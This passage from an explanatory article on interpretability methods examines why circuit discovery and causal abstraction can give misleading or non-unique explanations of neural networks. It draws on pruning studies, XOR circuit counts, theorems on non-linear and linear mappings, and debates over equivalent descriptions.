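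To separate the accounts, we need inputs on which only one of the concepts is true, such as a mention of Paris, Texas, or a prompt that begins by supposing that France has moved its capital to Lyon. The table shows the values we would expect in layers 1 and 2 for these inputs.

| City named | Name-first | Capital-first | Both units track the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
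| Lyon | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last column is a reminder that both accounts could be wrong. The network may have no separate representation of "capital" at all.

### Readable circuits that miss the mechanism

Researchers have found the same problem in trained language models. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero. For each of several narrow tasks, they pruned the model to a circuit small enough to read. A later replication also found small, readable circuits, but many of them did not match what the full model was doing.

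In one task, the model should complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", the pronoun for the first person. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't simply have been using the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences.

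Other circuits left out a step. In a simpler pronoun task, one attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the circuit's remaining features were nearly inactive on everything except names. Pruning also changed the meaning of some units. One was active on male names in the full model, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign.

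Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar score on the real pronouns.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The method selects for small circuits that do the task, without testing whether their units behave as they do in the full model. In an online reply, another researcher suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the units outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once, so that the circuit couldn't rely on one particular combination of deletions.

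### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search for every explanation of a given kind. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

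They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every part of the network as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron's activations could represent.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, keeping only mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

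The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

The larger number is weaker evidence of a problem than the 159 mappings, because those interpretations only had to fit the activations and outputs of a circuit cut out of the network. Many might fail an intervention on the intact network. The 159 mappings had already passed interventions, yet they disagree about which intermediate concepts the network uses or where it represents them. We have to settle both before asking which concept influences which.

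As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

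*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied in controlled ways, the search returned circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but the models answered "Simba" when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the main character's name. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 28 cases, replacing the whole group's activations changed the preferred answer. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

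Two such subsets can both be real circuits, because a model can have redundant parts, like the two "Texas" features that could each activate "say Austin". The explanations conflict only if they predict different results for the same edit.

An intervention test can also appear to confirm the wrong label for a group of neurons. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because they had nearly the same values on every question. The 27% drop therefore doesn't show that these neurons carried information about the capital.

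### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the choice of mapping can make causal abstraction meaningless. They allow the mapping to be any invertible function of a layer's activations, and make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
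3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task passes every interchange test on the network. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table. For each swap, it can supply activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer.

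With unrestricted mappings, adding prompts about a capital that has moved to Lyon would no longer resolve the Paris example. As long as both accounts give the network's answers to the new prompts, some mapping will make each one fit.

Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible mappings to see whether this happens in practice. The mappings matched Pythia models, given a version of the Mary-and-John task, to a simple algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. A non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the computation.

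In a second experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both unmatched. Linear mappings became much less accurate at the third layer, as if the network no longer represented the separate comparisons in an accessible form. Non-linear mappings were close to perfectly accurate at every layer. Researchers often infer the direction of influence from the order of layers. If the mapping can place a concept at almost any layer, it can also change which of two concepts comes first.

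The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that training will find it or that the mapping will work on inputs outside the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low.

### Restricting the mapping to linear ones

One response is to allow only linear mappings. Later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction, which is some reason to expect models to store concepts this way. Requiring linearity also rules out elaborate lookup tables. As the largest Pythia model in Sutter and colleagues' experiment learned the naming task, a linear mapping's accuracy rose at roughly the same pace as the model's own, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout.

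However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also indicate an influence that doesn't exist. This requires only one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, even if the model never connects them.

A model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose it represents gender as $g$, which is −1 for the man and 1 for the woman, and grammatical number as $n$, which is −1 for both. It writes "are" only if $n$ is positive. We can also describe the same activations with the coordinates $g$ and $w=n-g$, because this change of coordinates is linear and invertible.

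| Base | Source | $g$ after the swap | $w$, unchanged | $n=w+g$ | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Woman | Man | −1 | −2 | −3 | is |

The swaps match an absurd algorithm in which a woman takes a plural verb. The mapping links gender to number because it holds $w$ fixed, so changing gender $g$ also changes number $n$. Holding $n$ fixed instead would have shown no influence of gender.

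*Parasite Features* reports such a mapping for Pythia-1b, made up of a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but a second theorem shows that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

Addition provides a more plausible case. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a person would carry a one. Using the same kind of mapping, the researchers found a "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B whose value they could swap between sums to change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed both dimensions that the mapping used, accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could have hidden some of the damage, but the result suggests that the model normally adds without those dimensions.

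The researchers also propose a geometric check, which compares the direction that separates the prompts with the one that changes the output. The two were at right angles in both suspect cases, but could line up for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform. A right angle is a useful warning sign, but as with harmfulness and refusal, it would not be evidence against an influence if the directions were at different layers.

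### Demanding predictions on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the 2025 theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under a very complicated mapping, since the mapping lets a researcher control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would succeed on variations of a task, such as using prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

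This requirement would rule out the mapping that failed on unfamiliar names. It wouldn't rule out every false account, because the mappings in *Parasite Features* still worked on test prompts not used in training. New prompts help only if the competing accounts imply different results for them. In the gender example, no swap is needed to reject the absurd algorithm. It implies that the unedited model will write "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but the model doesn't.

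### Accepting several descriptions

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system differently but predict the same results. A network could likewise have several acceptable explanations if each predicts its behaviour and helps researchers control it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that the same two causal models can be aligned in several ways.

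Equivalent descriptions can have different causal arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which the task is to compare two pairs of objects. In the ordinary description, one variable represents "the first pair matches", another represents "the second pair matches", and the answer is "yes" if the two variables are equal. In the alternative, the second variable is the final verdict, computed directly from all four objects, and the answer copies it. Each description can be converted exactly into the other.

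| Edit | Ordinary description | Alternative description |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Set "the first pair matches" to false | Yes | No |

"The first pair matches" influences the answer in one description but not in the other. The descriptions are still equivalent because the same edit translates differently in each. To reproduce the ordinary edit in the alternative description, we would also have to change the rule for the verdict so that the verdict is true whenever the second pair differs.

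Both descriptions are therefore reasonable for predicting the answer, but a claim about influence has to specify the edit. If a real network has a unit for "the first pair matches", a researcher can change only that unit in its layer and observe the answer. The result doesn't depend on which description the researcher prefers.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which reversible changes of description preserve every possible match between concepts and blocks of features. We can recode the features within each block and reorder the blocks, provided we keep track of where each block went. Any other reversible change breaks at least one possible match, although a particular one may survive. The conversion between the two descriptions above isn't guaranteed to preserve the match, because it mixes two variables that stood for different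 concepts.

The same distinction applies to SAE dictionaries. If two dictionaries split "Texas" into different features but both keep them separate from the "Dallas" features, a researcher who edits each group as a whole should find the same influence between the concepts with either dictionary. If one dictionary has a feature that combines "Dallas" and "Texas", as happens with absorption, the results may differ.
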